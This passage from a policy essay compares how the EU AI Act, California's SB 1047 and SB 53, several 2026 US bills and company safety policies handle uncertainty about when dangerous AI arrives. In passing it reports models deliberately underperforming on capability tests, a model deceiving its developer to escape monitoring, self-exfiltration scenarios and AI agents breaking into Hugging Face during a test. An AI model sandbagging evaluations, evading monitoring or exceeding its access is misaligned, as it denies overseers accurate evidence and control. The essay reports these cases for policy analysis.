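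The AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest a low chance of timely warning, because AI could go from helping researchers to outclassing them within months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change, but they also doubt that restriction gains much time. If the loss from early arrival under immediate restriction were 450 instead of 300, the expected loss of restricting at once would be 122, and Prepare would again be the better option. To choose between the two options, the minister therefore needs a view on how much warning there will be and how long a restriction would hold, neither of which a list of scenarios can supply.

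Policies that suit every future may also be too weak for the worst one. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. But quick measures that everyone accepts can still do little against the danger that worries one side most.

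Members of the two camps have looked for policies they can all support. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own and that companies should be open about what they are building. They also support independent audits, government tracking of AI's abilities and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. A ministry could start on all of these measures without deciding whose forecast is right. People who want the whole industry to pause would hardly consider them enough.

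## How laws, governments and AI companies act on the uncertainty

Very few AI laws include a date for the arrival of advanced AI or a probability of disaster. Lawmakers usually pick something officials can observe, such as how much computation a company used to train a model, and decide who has to prove what. Both choices imply a view of the uncertainty, even if lawmakers don't state it.

### The EU's compute threshold

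The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Taken literally, this would require regulators to estimate a probability for every danger, but Article 51 lets them use training computation instead for the most capable general-purpose models. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes it has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times the 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

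The threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A developer whose model is above it may argue that the model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can still designate a model below it on other grounds, such as test results or number of users, but then has to make the case itself. This is a reasonable way to handle a danger that nobody can measure, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computation it will use.

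The threshold's weakness is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, as they did in the early 2020s, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 would take a ninth of that, about 10²⁴, in mid-2026. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so nobody had to forecast these gains in 2024, but the threshold has to be kept up to date.

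### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and to take reasonable care that it didn't cause or enable critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to judge, before finishing a model, whether it might do something no model had ever done, but they wouldn't have had to predict when AI would gain any particular ability.

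Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message he argued that a rule based on size could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems very similar to a forecast. His criticism of relying on size is fair, but it is a better argument for adding other criteria, as the EU did, than for having no rule.

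State legislators turned from liability to transparency, partly in response to the controversy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed one of the resulting bills, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, follow their own plans, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Because the state doesn't decide how much risk is too much, SB 53 needs only a threshold to determine who is covered and information from those developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around this approach in US states and abroad.

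The word "foreseeable" excludes ignorance, since a company can't describe its plans for a harm nobody has thought of. Incident reports could fill part of that gap, depending on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws of California and New York require actual harm, such as death or injury, for some kinds of incident. A federal draft of June 2026 dropped that condition but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so a government that receives reports only of injuries will learn more slowly.

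### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the leadership of Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind these laws an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its dangers and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. The 2026 edition warns that governments acting on thin evidence may adopt useless or even harmful rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. It doesn't tell governments which of these risks to prefer.

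A state that isn't ready to restrict AI can require companies to provide the evidence it lacks, much of which only they have, as SB 53 does. This helps only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on and someone has the power to do so.

### The June order in the United States

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the attitude of US officials changed markedly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As written, the order only provides for the government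 to get information, without requiring a company to prove its model safe or the government to prove it dangerous.

In practice officials went further. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed suspended for nearly three weeks. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Officials could do this within days, without a forecast, a published threshold or a stated standard of proof. But this means companies can't tell in advance how much danger would lead to a refusal, and the public can't tell whether officials were too strict or too lenient.

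### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ most in who bears the burden of proof and what has to be proved.

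The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, comes closer than any other rule here to treating AI as a matter of risk in Knight's sense. It makes protection against catastrophe acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both. This compares expected values, but the text has no figures and no instructions for assessors who can't find a probability. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. One assessor might put that chance at 1% and another at 20%, and they would reach opposite verdicts while both following the Act.

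Private assessors, licensed by the government and paid by the largest developers, would make these judgments. The July text at least requires applicants for a licence to explain how their tests will keep up with the technology, and assessors lose the licence if the technology makes their methods obsolete.

To block a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers sets a similar test but requires a judge to order the halt, CNA reports. To judge whether a risk is imminent, officials would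 need a forecast for the next few weeks or months, but not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A model would stay on the market if experts could say only that a catastrophe was possible.

The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Oddly, the regulator must review that threshold at least every two years but may only raise it. The usual reason to raise a threshold is that ordinary models have come to exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithms keep improving at 200% a year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a new company could build an equally capable one without being covered. Trahan has since revised the bill, mainly so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider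 it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent assessors, but it reverses the default by keeping a model off the market while the evidence is inconclusive. The choice between the two bills therefore matters most for the models that experts understand least. Schiff doesn't think companies can be left to resolve such doubts themselves. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he cites the profit motive and the pressure that faster competitors put on careful companies.

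The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, or require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

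A limit on how fast AI abilities grow works even if nobody knows when a dangerous one will arrive. A time horizon of eight hours that doubles every 135 days reaches a working year in about three years. If a regulator allowed only one doubling a year, that would take eight years, which would give society more time whether the danger begins at month-long tasks or year-long ones. But the regulator would need a scale for measuring ability and some view of what rate is safe. A company could also stay within the limit while its models gained a dangerous ability that the scale didn't measure.

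Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something simpler in November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This requires no scale of ability beyond a definition of "powerful", but it would slow each generation by three months at most. Amodei rejects a full pause, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Supporters of the ban don't need a timeline, because it would do little harm if such systems were never going to be built. However, the definition is very broad and might cover a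 system no more capable than a good professional.

| Rule | Who has to prove something | What officials need |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer above the threshold, the Commission below it | A count of computation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The state, if it sued a developer for lack of care | A threshold, and a judgment of what harm was foreseeable |
| SB 53 | Nobody | A threshold, then information |
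| June 2026 order | Nobody, on paper | Information |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The government, to block a model | A threshold, and a short-range forecast of catastrophe |
| MONITOR Act | In effect the developer, before release | A verdict on each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer, to meet federal standards | Test results, and a safe rate of growth if CAISI sets limits |

### Company thresholds

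AI companies faced the same problem before most governments did, and they too avoided dates. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the policies of three of them. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The names differ but the procedure is much the same:

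1. Describe an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
2. Decide which safeguards a model with that ability would need.
3. Test each new model for the ability.
4. If the model has it, withhold the model until the safeguards are in place.

A policy of this kind is the same whether the ability arrives in 2027 or 2047, so people with very different timelines can agree to it. It still needs a rule for inconclusive tests. One option is to put the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

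The testing schedules still depend on a forecast. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to reassess a model once effective compute had grown fourfold, among other conditions. In the first version of its policy, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. At the growth rate measured for 2020 to 2025, 10.7-fold a year, those increases take about seven and nine months. The companies were in effect predicting that a model wouldn't go from clearly safe to dangerous within that time, or that a safety margin would cover the difference.

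The tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models could deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. A company that acts only when a test clearly shows a dangerous capability will therefore tend to act late.

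### One company at a time

Mengesha thinks these policies work well for "local gating", meaning one company's decision about one model, but adapt poorly to what happens elsewhere. Each policy covers the dangers separately, and none includes a plan for combinations of them, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. No company's threshold covers a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself, and cloud providers, regulators and rival companies would be discussing that situation for the first time during the crisis.

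Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. They often raise enough when they know how much is needed, but contributions collapse when the amount is uncertain, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Each person expects the others to give too little, so sees no point in giving much. AI companies that disagree about which abilities are dangerous have a similar reason to doubt that their rivals will hold back.

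Competition can also weaken a company's own promises. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has passed the same threshold without them. The proposals state this condition openly, but it means the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little while others carried on. Companies do still slow down by choice. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders could not have predicted that delay from a published threshold.

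Mengesha tentatively proposes a public registry as a remedy. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each record what they would do in a given set of scenarios, what would prompt them to do it, and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a written plan limits their freedom and a false alarm damages their credibility.

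According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), a bill that Schiff and other members of Congress introduced in July would let companies agree among themselves to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, provided they gave written notice first. This would remove one obstacle to companies acting together, but it wouldn't require them to do so.

### How long rules take

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for tests. The institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models had some advantages, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network,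 and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, AI went from beating the easier network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress had waited for proof that AI could take over a network, and had passed the act on the day in April when Mythos did so, most of the act would have taken effect in October 2027. That is at least ten months after AI beat the institute's hardest network.

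In its *Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling at least every eight months. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for general tasks in 2025. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become at these rates between the day a law passes and the day each measure is due.

| Measure | Time after the law passes | If task length doubles every 8 months | If it doubles every 135 days |
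|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: rules on keeping the ability to shut AI down | 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): minimum requirements for safety plans | 180 days | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): companies' published plans and first audits | 1 year | 2.8 times | 6.5 times |
| SAFE AI Act (draft): most measures | 18 months | 4.8 times | 17 times |

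Legislators also need time to pass a law. Obernolte and Trahan published a first draft of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill seven weeks later, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and told an audience that it was "a frustratingly slow process". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

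A bill that contains no forecasts can still depend on one through its starting date. If the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so on their view the bill's limits on automated research would come too late to control it. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is about right, the 18-month delay matters much less. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, but add that the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which covers the worst cases if officials recognise them in time.

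Governments can act faster without passing a new law. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June took effect immediately. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so a company that misses the deadline may face no penalty.

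### The case against acting early

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. Trump has gone further, calling the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and warning that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, according to WLRN. The policy analyst Ball makes a more detailed version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft law that would require developers to be transparent but set a three-year national "learning period". Its purpose is to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations" while people find out what AI actually does.

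Rules written in a hurry can fail to cover the problem they respond to. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

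Rules may also take effect before anyone can apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to assess models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. If CAISI could properly examine ten models a year and companies released twenty, it would have to delay half of them or approve them without a proper examination. A market of private assessors would have to start from nothing, and the institute suggests that with only about five leading companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent. The EU has had a similar problem. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

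Bad rules can also be hard to remove. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation that promotes independent assessors, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The statement supported the FRONTIER Act, which leaves much of the detail to assessors.

These are good reasons to draft carefully, but anyone who supports a three-year learning period also has to believe that little will go irreversibly wrong during it. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every eight months, it grows 23-fold in that time.

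Whether a government should act before it has good evidence of a danger depends largely on the kind of action. Suppose the evidence will come eight months before the harm begins, and a law takes 18 months to start working. If Congress waits for the evidence, people are unprotected for ten months, which costs $10 billion at $1 billion of damage a month. Congress could instead pass a law today that stays dormant until the evidence arrives. If keeping the staff and tests ready costs $50 million a year, this is worth it when the chance that the evidence will arrive in a given year is above 0.5%. If the law restricted companies from the start, at a cost of $1 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 10%.

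The objections to premature rules therefore count much more against restrictions than against hiring staff, developing tests or collecting information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill before Congress, would do little more than collect information. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They think AI companies are best placed to measure it, but that each may be reluctant to be the first to share its figures. A dormant power to restrict is more controversial than monitoring, because a government could misuse it or activate it on weak evidence. The July text of the FRONTIER Act limits this danger by making emergency orders expire and requiring the government to justify them, but the June order has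 no comparable test for withholding a model.
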